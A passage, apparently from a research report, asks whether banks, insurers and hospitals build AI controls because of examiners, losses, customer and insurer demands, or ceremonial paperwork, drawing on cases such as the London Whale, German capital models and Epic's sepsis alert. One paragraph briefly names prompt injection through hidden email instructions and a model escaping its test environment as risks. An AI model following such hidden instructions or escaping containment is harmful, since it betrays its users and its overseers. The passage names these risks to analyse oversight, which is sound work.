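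To separate the effect of supervision from that of size, researchers would need to compare credit unions with banks of similar size, preferably ones that use the same vendor's model. The best candidates are probably institutions with $1 billion to $30 billion in assets, because the 2011 guidance generally covered banks of that size and the 2026 guidance is mainly for larger ones. If these banks validated more than credit unions did before the change and still do afterwards, habits formed under the old guidance may be outlasting it.

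Close supervision doesn't guarantee good controls. Between 2019 and 2023 the OCC reviewed AI at seven large banks, and many of them managed the risks satisfactorily. But some had classified their AI models as low risk, which can mean less frequent testing and looser governance, and all seven provided little information on how they checked for bias. The OCC made recommendations but issued no matters requiring attention. A bank that wants less scrutiny of a model can classify it as lower risk, and an examiner who looks only at the highest-risk models won't notice.

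### Banks and non-bank lenders

Non-bank lenders make many of the same loans as banks but don't take deposits, and they now make more than half of US mortgages. The bank regulators' model-risk guidance doesn't apply to independent non-bank lenders. States license and examine them, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) supervises mortgage lenders and some others. The CFPB told GAO that its examinations focus on consumer law whether or not a lender uses AI. Its examiners are therefore more likely to ask whether a credit model discriminates than whether anyone has independently checked its loss forecasts.

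If examiners are the main cause of controls, banks should validate their loss forecasts more thoroughly than non-banks making similar loans, but the two should differ less in how they test for discrimination. The surveys in the previous section don't separate these kinds of testing. In the Cambridge survey, fintechs adopted AI faster than banks. Examiners may be slowing banks down, but banks' older computer systems could also explain the difference.

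The closest evidence comes from investment advisers, which are also outside the bank guidance. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined about 30 advisers on how they governed and disclosed their use of AI. According to GAO, most had no comprehensive AI policies and several had misrepresented how they used AI. The seven banks in the OCC's review did better, but they were large and many advisers are small. The SEC was also looking for firms that deserved a closer examination, so the advisers it examined may not have been typical.

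Firms can also choose whether to be banks, which makes any comparison with non-banks harder to interpret. Greg Buchak and colleagues estimated in 2018 that heavier regulation of banks explained about 60% of the growth in non-banks' share of mortgage lending between 2007 and 2015. Some of that business probably moved because lenders wanted fewer examiners. If non-banks turn out to have weaker controls, that may be because firms that dislike controls choose not to be banks, and those firms might have evaded controls even if they had been examined.

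The two groups are also hard to separate. Many online lenders make their loans through a partner bank, which has to answer for the arrangement in its own examinations. A lender whose partner bank demands a validation report may have much the same paperwork as a bank. Comparing lenders with and without partner banks would show how far an examiner's influence reaches, although banks probably choose the better-run lenders as partners.

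### Looser rules and more questions in 2026

The US is now testing the examiner view on banks. Regulators loosened the model-risk guidance in April 2026 and have also made formal criticism harder to issue. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed limiting these criticisms, called matters requiring attention, to violations of law and practices that could materially harm a bank's finances. At a large bank, an assistant that misquotes fees would probably not justify one, even if no one had ever tested it.

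The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop their recent limits on criticism by bank examiners, warning that the limits could obstruct oversight of growing AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Supporters of the limits argue that examiners had spent too much time on process and documents and too little on the risks that make banks fail.

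Supporters and critics of the limits can both cite Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve found in its review that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. When one of the bank's models showed too much interest-rate risk, managers changed the model's assumptions instead of reducing the risk. Supporters see the case as evidence that a long list of findings can distract from the few that matter. Critics can reply that examiners were too slow to escalate, as the Federal Reserve also concluded. On either reading, the case is a problem for the view that examiners cause good controls, because the bank received plenty of criticism and still didn't fix its problems in time.

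Examiners have been asking more about AI even as formal criticism has become harder. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) describes a June 2026 Reuters report that OCC and Federal Reserve examiners were raising AI in routine examinations. They asked whether a system could reach or infer data it had no permission to use, whether the bank could shut the system down, and whether suppliers and their subcontractors met the bank's standards. The questions were reportedly meant only to help regulators understand how banks use AI.

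By October, three US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese AI models, whether they used AI agents for cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. In *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) also reported that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. Both this report and the June one relied on unnamed sources.

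So examiners may be looking at AI more often while having less power to demand changes. In the earlier calculation, a bank reviewed its assistant because it saw a 40% chance of a costly finding. If the higher bar cuts that chance to 20%, the expected cost of skipping the review falls from $220,000 to $160,000, which is less than the $200,000 cost of the review. Examiners' questions could offset some of this effect. A manager who has to tell an examiner that the bank can't shut down its assistant may well fix the problem out of embarrassment, or for fear that the next administration will be stricter.

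If banks strengthen their controls in late 2026, examiners won't be the only plausible cause. Anand and colleagues mention a recent hack of South Korean banks in which the attacker probably used AI agents, according to the security company CrowdStrike. They also report that JPMorgan chief executive Jamie Dimon had urged other corporate leaders to join an industry group on AI risks. Banks that read about such attacks have good reason to check their own systems regardless of what examiners ask.

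Banks had only about seven months to respond to the new guidance before December 2026, and it isn't yet clear whether they have cut their validation teams or stopped reviewing models every year. Examination findings are confidential, so outsiders will mostly have to rely on totals such as GAO's count of 17. A fall in that number would be hard to interpret, because it could result from the higher threshold for issuing findings as easily as from better controls. The share of new AI systems that banks validate before launch would be more informative, especially if researchers could compare systems launched before and after April 2026.

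## The view that losses, customers and experience cause early adoption

A bank that uses a faulty credit model to make loans loses its own money, whether or not regulators inspect it. Its customers and insurers may also want proof that it controls its AI, and it employed people who could test models long before chatbots existed. If these factors are strong enough, banks would have built most of their controls without supervisors, and frontier labs under similar pressures might do the same.

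### When a control pays for itself

A firm that thinks only of its own money will pay for a control when:

cost of the control < reduction in the chance of failure × the firm's own loss from a failure

Suppose a new credit model has a 10% chance of containing a serious fault that would cost the bank $8 million in bad loans. Validation costs $300,000 and cuts that chance to 3%. The bank's expected saving is:

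(10% − 3%) × $8 million = $560,000

The bank gains $260,000 on average by validating, so it doesn't need an examiner to tell it to. The same reasoning applies to an online retailer's fraud model or an insurer's prices.

Now suppose the bank is checking an assistant that might wrongly tell customers they don't qualify for help with their repayments. The costs, the chances and the total harm are the same as before, but $7.2 million of the harm falls on customers and $800,000 on the bank, through complaints and closed accounts. The bank's expected saving is 7% × $800,000 = $56,000, so it skips a review that would have saved the bank and its customers an expected $560,000 in total.

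Liability can make a company count its customers' losses when it decides whether a control is worth the cost. In this example, the bank would have to expect to pay nearly half of its customers' losses for the review to be worthwhile. Many customers who lose small amounts never sue, and those who do may not win much. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's false statement about bereavement fares and ordered it to pay one passenger about C$800. An airline could lose many such cases before they cost as much as a thorough review.

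Even full liability gives a firm too little incentive to prevent harm that exceeds what it owns. If a $200 million safeguard lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, it prevents $1 billion of expected harm. But a frontier lab worth $100 billion can lose no more than that, so the safeguard reduces its own expected loss by only $100 million, and the lab has no financial reason to buy it. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment-proof" problem.

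The argument also assumes that firms estimate their own losses well, which they often don't. Zillow, a property website with no sector supervisor, used an algorithm to help price the houses it bought for resale. It bore the losses itself, yet in 2021 it overpaid for so many houses that it wrote off about $300 million in one quarter and closed its house-buying business. In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives after adopting a new model that roughly halved its measured risk. The model ran on spreadsheets, and one formula divided by a sum instead of an average. JPMorgan's reviewers had approved the model. The bank had money at stake, experienced staff and resident examiners, so the case is also a problem for the examiner view.

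The people who make decisions about a model rarely bear all the losses it causes. A trader whose bonus depends on this year's profit may welcome a model that understates risk, even if the shareholders would not.

### Staff who could already test models

Insurers have employed mathematicians to set premiums since the eighteenth century, and banks have long used credit scores. When chatbots arrived, banks and insurers already had staff who could scrutinize a model and committees to receive their findings.

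A company that already has a validation team can review an AI system at lower cost. Suppose reviewing a customer assistant would save either a bank or a retailer $150,000 in expected losses. The bank's validation team can do the review for $80,000 of staff time, while the retailer, which has no such team, would have to pay consultants $250,000. The bank does the review and the retailer doesn't, although they face the same risk and no examiner is involved. The bank can also start sooner because it doesn't have to find reviewers.

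The hospital survey fits this account, since hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them. Technology companies' high survey scores fit it too. However, a validator who has spent ten years on credit scores may not know how to make a language model reveal private data. Deloitte found that large banks tended to do worse on staff skills than on policies, so experience may have made it easier to set up the committees but not to do the testing.

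### What banks and hospitals ask of model providers

Before a bank lets a supplier handle its data, it usually sends the supplier a questionnaire, which can run to hundreds of questions. Banks typically ask AI providers where they store the data, who can read it, whether they will train models on it, and which other companies are involved. They also ask for evidence, such as an outside auditor's report on the provider's security. Some of the answers then become promises in the contract. The provider might agree to report a security breach within a fixed time, let the bank audit it, give notice before replacing a model, and return the data when the contract ends.

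These demands pass up the supply chain. If the bank buys its assistant from a small software company that uses a frontier lab's model, the software company has to get most of the answers from the lab, which needs some of them from the company that runs its data centres.

HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires a hospital to have a further agreement, called a "business associate agreement", before it sends identifiable patient records to a provider. The agreement limits what the provider may do with the records and requires it to protect them, report breaches, hold its subcontractors to the same terms, and return or destroy the records when the agreement ends, if it can. The agreement deals with privacy, so a provider can comply fully and still supply a model that gives bad medical advice.

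Model providers have changed their terms in ways that match these demands. In March 2023 OpenAI stopped training on data that businesses sent through its API unless they opted in. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google began signing agreements with healthcare customers for some of their services. Providers also let business customers keep using a dated version of a model for a time, so that a bank's test results don't suddenly become obsolete. In 2023 several of them promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over a model's output. In January 2025 Anthropic announced its certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

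Customers probably caused much of this, because the labs depend on their money. PitchBook (2026), which analyses companies for investors, reported that business customers provided 80% of Anthropic's revenue and that more than 1,000 of them paid over $1 million a year. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributed the company's lead over its rivals largely to its early focus on business customers. A lab that depends on these customers can't easily ignore a question that every large bank asks.

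But customers have been much less successful in making providers pay for mistakes. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that standard contracts cap the provider's liability at 12 months of fees and contain no promise about performance. A bank that pays $2 million a year and loses $50 million through a model's error could therefore recover at most $2 million. Some counterparties get better terms. Sellers's *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026) reports that the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing disclosed uncapped indemnities.

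The caps matter because the customer is usually the one taken to court. Hill and Pocock observe in the Gallagher Re report, *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, that courts and regulators increasingly hold the firm using an AI system accountable for its failures, rather than the vendor. Most executives in the 2024 Stanford survey thought developers should be responsible. A firm that discovers it will bear the loss has more reason to test the model, but the lab, which could fix the model, has less reason to test it.

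### Insurance exclusions and new cover

An insurer that pays for a firm's accidents has its own reason to care about the firm's controls. It can charge firms less for good controls or refuse to cover firms that lack them. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, for example, many cyber insurers began to require customers to protect their accounts with a second login step as well as a password.

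Until recently, ordinary business insurance policies rarely mentioned AI, so an insurer might have to pay for an AI-related accident without ever having priced the risk. Lawyers call this "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares it with the "silent cyber" cover of twenty years ago, which insurers replaced with exclusions and separate cyber policies.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced three optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. The other two remove only part of that cover. Carrier Management (2026) also describes an "absolute" exclusion that the insurer Berkley introduced in 2025 for policies covering company directors, professional errors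 and trustees. This exclusion reportedly applies even when a firm fails to notice that someone else's content came from AI.

It isn't yet clear how many insurers use these exclusions. In July 2026 one of the people who wrote the Insurance Services Office's wording still didn't know, although a lawyer who represents clients in insurance disputes had seen insurers increasingly ask state regulators for permission to use it. She expected insurers to adopt it quickly, but thought some would charge extra for AI risk instead. According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers that address AI explicitly exclude it more often than they cover it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reported that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far, but warned that this could change quickly if exclusions became common.

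Insurers aren't reacting mainly to large payouts. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, referred in October 2026 to "very limited claim activity to date". Doyle also warned that a broad exclusion would cause confusion. Brokers arrange cover for businesses, so we would expect them to oppose exclusions, but the limited claims he describes are evidence against the idea that losses have already taught firms to be careful.

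Insurers worry that many customers could have the same accident at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the accidents are independent, the total will rarely exceed $20 million. If all 1,000 firms rely on the same language model, and a flaw in it causes them all to claim in the same year once a century, the average yearly payout is still $10 million, but the insurer owes $1 billion in the bad year. Lyons gives a smaller example, in which a badly calibrated inspection system on a production line passes thousands of identical defective goods before anyone notices.

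A few insurers now sell separate AI cover. Munich Re offers a warranty on a model's performance. Armilla, a specialist firm, launched cover in 2025 that requires continuing assessments of the model's quality, which is the clearest case of an insurer demanding proof of control. Testudo, another specialist, began covering businesses against lawsuits over generative AI in January 2026. There seems to be demand, since 63% of executives in a survey by Munich Re and its subsidiary ERGO wanted to buy insurance against AI risks, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. The same article explains that insurers have trouble rewarding good controls because, without independent access to a model, they may charge everyone more to allow for their own uncertainty. A firm that tests carefully then gets little discount for it.

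Insurance exclusions for AI have mixed effects on controls. A retailer that loses its cover bears the whole loss from its AI assistant, so more controls become worth buying. But an insurer that excludes AI has no reason to ask how the retailer tests it. Some firms may instead use less AI, which is Allen's (2026) concern in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.

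Insurance may not be available for the largest risks. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that there might be no single insurer able to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) suggests spreading such risks through reinsurance and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. That would make more money available to victims, but investors would still need someone to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

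### The growth in AI lawsuits

Gallagher Re counted more than 700 US lawsuits over generative AI between 2020 and 2025. They increased by 978% from 2021 to 2025, and by 137% in the last year. The data came from Testudo, which sells insurance against these lawsuits. The growth started from almost nothing, and 700 cases in six years is very few compared with the roughly 300,000 civil cases that US federal courts receive every year.

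The consultancy J.S. Held counts disputes more narrowly. Its tracker contained 468 by the end of September 2026, including 115 filed that year, according to EconoTimes' *J.S. Held Adds 42 AI Disputes as Scrutiny Extends to Corporate Oversight* (2026). By mid-year the firm had counted 73 new filings, which it described as 86% of the total for 2025, according to figures carried by the news agency AAP. That implies about 85 filings in 2025. At the pace of the first nine months, 2026 would end with about 153, an increase of 80%. Both counts show fast growth, but their totals differ widely.

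The subject of the lawsuits matters more for controls than the number of plaintiffs. In Gallagher Re's data, a third of cases concerned patents, copyright, or privacy and personal data. Lawsuits like these give labs a reason to be careful about where their training data comes from, but little reason to test whether a model is dangerous. The settlements can be large. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a copyright case, and its insurance didn't cover the full amount.

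J.S. Held (2026) describes a shift from disputes about how companies build AI systems to disputes about how the systems behave. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the accusations resemble those that Meta settled in August over teenagers' use of social media. Other plaintiffs have sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT encouraged users to kill themselves, according to S&P Global. If such cases succeed, the labs will have to count some harm to the public among their own costs.

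Shareholders also filed 30% more securities class actions in the first half of 2026, and Randall (2026), in *AI lawsuits surge to dominate securities class action filings in 2026*, attributes much of the activity to AI. These cases are usually about what a company told investors, so a company can reduce its risk by describing its AI more modestly without changing the AI.

J.S. Held expects courts to look at test results, system logs and records of human review. A firm can use good records to show that it took reasonable care. But if its tests found a problem that it didn't fix, the results give a plaintiff strong evidence against it, so its lawyers may prefer that nobody run the tests. Bank examinations don't discourage testing in this way because what a bank shows its examiners is confidential.

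### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), developed from a 2019 draft, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic propose a way to use market pressure without relying on customers to supply it. A government would decide what result it wants, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private companies to act as regulators if they could show they were able to achieve it. Firms that build or use AI would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, but could choose which.

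The private regulators would write detailed requirements, monitor their clients and penalise violations. For example, one overseeing banks might require access to a continuous sample of each bank's transactions and run its own software to check how the bank's AI performed. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better and cheaper ways of checking AI than a government agency could build. They don't want to leave decisions about values to industry, so elected governments would still set the goals.

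Firms might choose the most lenient regulator. Issuers paid credit-rating agencies to rate their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that failed in 2007 and 2008. The pollution auditors in Gujarat reported more truthfully once factories stopped choosing and paying them. Hadfield and Clark respond that the government would audit the private regulators against the required results and could control how they compete.

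Judging regulators by results works best when the results are frequent enough to count. A government can compare two regulators by how many fraudulent payments their client banks approve, but not by how many catastrophes their client labs cause if neither group is likely to cause any in most decades. A lenient regulator would look as good as a strict one until a disaster happened. For frontier models, the government would have to judge how good the testing is, which requires much of the expertise that the proposal was meant to find elsewhere.

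The proposal also concedes something to the examiner view, because firms would buy regulation only when the government made them.

### How much of this pressure came from rules

Rules created some of the expertise that banks supposedly brought to AI on their own. Since the 1970s, US lending rules have allowed a credit score to use an applicant's age only if the lender validates the score statistically and revalidates it periodically. In 1996, international capital rules let banks use their own models to calculate capital for trading risks, but only if they back-tested the models and had an independent risk unit. The 2011 guidance led to substantial compliance spending. Similarly, state law generally requires a qualified actuary to certify that an insurer has set aside enough money for claims.

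Before the 2008 crisis, banks also had strong financial reasons to test their models, but many did it badly. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, argues that banks relied on models that underestimated how much losses would coincide, without enough independent challenge. If the prospect of losing money were sufficient, those banks would have tested their models well. A defender of the loss view can reply that the crisis taught banks what bad models cost, and that they would have improved their testing even without the 2011 guidance. The guidance came too soon after the crisis to tell whether they would have.

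The contract demands also come partly from regulation. HIPAA requires the agreement between the hospital and its provider. In 2023 the federal bank regulators published joint guidance advising banks to seek audit rights, notice of incidents and control over subcontractors, and banks now ask AI providers for these terms. A lab that answers a bank's questionnaire may therefore be responding indirectly to the bank's examiner. But many software companies with no supervisor also ask their suppliers for outside security reports, so regulation can't explain all of the pressure. Comparing the contracts that labs sign with banks and with large retailers would help show how much it explains.

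### What customers don't ask for

Customers ask for what protects them, which is clearest in how providers treat people with no bargaining power. In August 2025, Anthropic began using consumers' chats to train its models unless they opted out, but it continued to exclude business customers' data. Both groups used the same models, so the difference lay in who the customer was.

Firms show the same tendency in their own testing. The seven large banks in the OCC's review gave little information about how they checked for bias, which mostly harms applicants, and more hospitals tested their models for accuracy than for bias. The loss argument predicts this, so these findings are evidence that it describes firms correctly, but they are also a reason to worry about relying on it.

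A bank has good reason to ask whether a lab's model will leak its data or follow instructions hidden in a customer's email. A model that resists such instructions is safer for everyone, so the bank's questions also help the public. But the bank gains almost nothing from asking whether the model could help a stranger make a biological weapon, or whether an unreleased model could escape from the lab's test environment. The bank might drop a lab that caused such a disaster, and the fear of losing many customers this way should make a lab more careful. However, customers can only punish a lab for failures they hear about, and they have no right to inspect models the lab hasn't offered them.

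## The view that regulated firms adopt documents more than working controls

Examiners use request lists, and customers use questionnaires, to ask firms for documents, which firms can often supply without changing what their systems do. On the third view, this explains much of regulated firms' apparent lead, which in the surveys was mainly in policies and processes.

### Formal structure and daily work

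This view comes from the sociology of organisations. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) distinguished an organisation's formal structure, meaning its offices, policies and programmes, from its day-to-day work. They argued that organisations adopt formal structures partly because courts, professions and the public expect a responsible organisation to have them. Most scholars then assumed that these structures existed because they coordinated work efficiently. A company with a safety department looks prudent and is harder to accuse of negligence, whether or not the department prevents accidents. Meyer and Rowan called such expectations "myths" because people accept them without checking the results.

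A structure that a firm adopts for appearances can get in the way of its work. General rules often fit particular cases badly, and a close inspection may reveal that staff ignore them. Meyer and Rowan predicted that organisations would respond by *decoupling*, which means keeping the formal structure while letting staff work as practical needs require, and avoiding close measurement of the results. They wrote that hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates. Accrediting bodies and government agencies often cooperate because they find it easier to accept credentials at face value than to inspect the work.

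They expected less decoupling where people can easily judge an organisation's output. A bank can count the defaults its credit model failed to predict, but it would struggle to count the misleading answers its customer assistant gave. If the theory is right, the bank's procedures should be more ceremonial for the assistant than for the credit model.

### When a policy counts as compliance

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination but doesn't tell employers which procedures to use. Employers responded by introducing written policies, grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices. In *Working law*, Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, argues that because the law is broad and ambiguous, managers largely shape what it means in practice. Almost every US company now has an antidiscrimination policy, yet women and minorities remain underrepresented, especially in senior jobs.

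Judges gradually accepted the employers' idea of compliance. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues traced how grievance procedures and similar structures became symbols of compliance, first within organisations and later in court. In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (2015), Krieger, Best and Edelman examined a representative sample of federal opinions from the Act's first 35 years. Employers were much more likely to win when a judge treated the existence of a procedure as evidence of fairness without asking whether it worked. The effect was greatest in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. These results don't prove that the winning employers had discriminated, since an employer with proper procedures may also treat people better.

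Some structures did work. Krieger and colleagues cite research in which hiring and promotion goals increased the number of women and minority managers when someone held the company accountable for meeting them. Diversity training and evaluations did little. The effective measures included a result that an outsider could check.

Krawiec points out in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* that several areas of US law reduce a company's liability if it can show that it has an "effective" compliance programme, although there is little evidence that such programmes prevent misconduct. If courts can't tell a good programme from a bad one, a company that cares only about its liability will buy the cheapest programme that looks convincing.

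### What an inspector can read

An examiner has limited time, and reading a test report is much quicker than repeating the test. Suppose an examiner has 40 hours to review a bank's models, reading a validation report takes two hours, and redoing the validation takes 200. The examiner can read 20 reports or complete a fifth of one validation. The bank's managers know this, so if they can afford one more employee, hiring someone who writes clear reports is a safer way to improve the result of the next examination than hiring someone who finds faults, because every fault found creates a record that the examiner may criticise.

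The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991. When a job has several parts and the reward depends on those that are easy to measure, people neglect the others. A firm can do this without lying, because an honest report of a weak test can satisfy an examiner who checks only that a report exists and that the right person signed it.

Power (1999), in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, described a similar pattern well beyond banking. Political demands for accountability led organisations to put their work into a form that auditors could check, but he doubted that audits could deliver the assurance people expected. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) explains why the practice survives criticism. Employees who repeatedly assemble evidence for auditors come to treat the records as the facts of performance, even if they know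 how much the records omit. They then extend the practice to areas where nobody required it.

Power conceded in *The audit society: Second thoughts* (Power, 2000) that many of his claims needed more empirical support. One way to test the theory is to see how regulated organisations' models and controls performed when they faced real trouble.

### JPMorgan's "London Whale"

JPMorgan lost about $6 billion in 2012 through its Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank hadn't lent out. The office held a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Rival traders nicknamed Bruno Iksil, who traded the portfolio in London, the "London Whale" because his positions were so big. The two fullest accounts are a JPMorgan task force report from January 2013 and a US Senate subcommittee report from March 2013.

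The office measured its risk partly by *value at risk* (VaR), an estimate of the most it would lose on all but the worst 5% of trading days. In January 2012 the office's VaR rose enough to push the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. Senior managers temporarily raised the limit to $140 million, partly because the office was about to introduce a new model that would produce a lower figure. When the new model took effect at the end of the month, the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. This brought the bank back within its limit, although the traders hadn't reduced their positions.

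An independent review group had to approve the model first. According to the task force, the office pressed the reviewers to hurry and had too little data for proper back-testing. The reviewers assumed that a more sophisticated model would be more accurate, so they didn't compare its results with the old model's. They noticed that the calculation depended on spreadsheets that staff filled in by copying and pasting, but they approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the process, which it never did.

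One of the spreadsheets divided each change by the sum of the old and new values instead of their average. If a price rises from 100 to 110, the correct result is 10 ÷ 105, or about 9.5%, but dividing by the sum gives 10 ÷ 210, or about 4.8%. The error made price movements look half as large as they were, and the task force concluded that it had probably lowered the VaR.

The portfolio's face value grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March 2012. The VaR model doesn't fully explain this, because some of the office's other risk measures showed the danger. Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. Staff recorded and circulated the breaches, but managers often raised the limit or let the breach continue. In May the bank announced a loss of about $2 billion, went back to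 the old model and corrected the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The losses eventually reached $6.2 billion.

On paper, the bank had most of what the 2011 guidance recommended, including an independent review group, a formal approval and a list of conditions. The OCC had examiners at the bank and knew about the limit breach and the new model, but Senate investigators found that it hadn't looked into either at the time. This is close to what Meyer and Rowan predicted, although the reviewers did spot two of the model's weaknesses and lacked only the standing to delay it. A defender of model risk management can fairly say that JPMorgan didn't follow the guidance, which called for effective challenge as well as a signature, but an examiner reading the file would still have found the signature.

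### German banks' approved models

JPMorgan's case is famous because its controls failed, so it can't show how common such failures are. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, studied banks across Germany, including many that never got into trouble. Under international rules that Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could use its own models to calculate how much capital it needed against each loan. The lower the model's estimate of the borrower's chance of default, the less capital the bank had to hold. Supervisors had to approve each model. The bank had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years, and had to validate it every year afterwards.

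Of the 1,603 banks in the study, 45 chose this approach. They moved their loans to it one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. A company might therefore have loans from two banks at once, only one of which was already using its estimate to determine its capital. Both banks were estimating the chance that the company would default within a year, so their figures should have been similar.

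Banks' default estimates for the same company in the same year were 22% to 29% lower when the estimates determined capital requirements. If one bank put a company's chance of default at 0.38%, the median in the study, a bank whose estimate determined its capital would report about 0.27% to 0.30%, which reduced the capital required for the loan by 12.5% to 17.5%. The approved models also predicted fewer defaults than actually happened, while the same banks' estimates for loans outside the new approach didn't have this bias. Behn and colleagues calculated that if the requirement had followed actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for loans under the approved models, 76% more than they had to hold.

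The banks also charged higher interest on the loans with the lower estimates, which suggests they knew these loans were risky. This resembles decoupling, because the banks reported one view of the risk to their supervisors and used another to set prices.

The bias was largest where it saved banks the most capital. It was greater for companies with a low chance of default, because a small change at that end of the scale reduces the capital required by the formula more. It was also greater at banks that were short of capital and at banks whose main business was lending. Banks that estimated more of the formula's inputs themselves showed a wider gap between required capital and actual losses. The pattern was weaker among the few companies with an outside credit rating, possibly because supervisors could compare the bank's estimate with the rating.

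Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud. Estimates for existing borrowers didn't fall when a portfolio moved to the new approach, and the problem was worse among loans the banks made afterwards. They compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Their data end in 2012, and later international rules limit how much capital a bank can save by using its own models, so the figures may not describe German banks today.

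Capital rules give banks an unusually direct reason to understate risk, but banks have no similarly direct reason to understate the error rate of a customer assistant. The closest parallel for AI is that some large banks labeled their models low-risk, although the OCC didn't say they did so to avoid testing.

### A sepsis alert in use before outside testing

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of a sepsis alert that hundreds of US hospitals were using. The alert came from Epic, the country's largest supplier of hospital record software. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the model scored 0.63 at telling patients with sepsis from those without, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83.

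At the threshold the researchers tested, the alert flagged 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Epic objected that the researchers hadn't adjusted the model to their hospital, which it advised customers to do.

The test predates several changes. In 2022 Epic changed how the model defined sepsis and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients before using it. In 2024 Epic released free software to help hospitals test models locally. The federal model card followed in 2025 and is about to end.

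The case is better evidence for the value of testing results than for the claim that regulation produces paperwork. The FDA hadn't reviewed the alert, and no federal rule then required hospitals to test it on their own patients, so nobody was producing documents to satisfy an inspector. Many hospitals relied on the developer's figure. The developer changed the product little more than a year after outsiders published a different one.

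### Credit Suisse

FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, reported in December 2023 that it had carried out 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse between 2018 and 2022, before the bank collapsed. It had recorded 382 points that needed action, 113 of them high or critical risks. In 2021, the bank lost about $5.5 billion when Archegos, an investment firm it had financed, failed. Lawyers the bank hired to investigate found that staff had let Archegos exceed its risk limits for months.

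Customers withdrew more than 100 billion Swiss francs from Credit Suisse in late 2022. On 15 March 2023, the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, and the Swiss central bank announced that the bank met its capital and liquidity requirements. Four days later, the authorities arranged its emergency sale to UBS.

FINMA said afterwards that it had reached the limits of its legal powers, and asked for new ones, including the power to fine banks. But in December 2024 a Swiss parliamentary inquiry criticised FINMA for never declaring, despite years of enforcement proceedings, that the bank had failed the test of proper business conduct, a condition of its licence. The inquiry also criticised the relief from capital rules that FINMA granted in 2017, which made the parent bank look stronger than it was.

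FINMA had reason to hesitate, because withdrawing that approval from a large bank could start the panic it was meant to prevent. A supervisor with few options between writing letters and threatening the licence will probably write many letters. Supervisors, like banks, can therefore produce documents that have little practical effect. Good documents didn't stop FINMA's inspectors from finding and recording serious faults, but those records, like the 31 open findings at Silicon Valley Bank, didn't lead to enough change.

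### Prevented failures and useful records

Famous failures are a biased sample. If a bank's validators review 1,000 models and catch 45 of the 50 that have serious faults, outsiders later see only the five failures, each with a signed approval on file. Anyone who studied only those five would conclude that validation never works, although it caught 90% of the seriously faulty models. Banks rarely publish the models they rejected, so the true catch rate is unknown. According to the OCC, well-run validation teams found errors in vendors' models before 2000, which suggests that the rate isn't zero.

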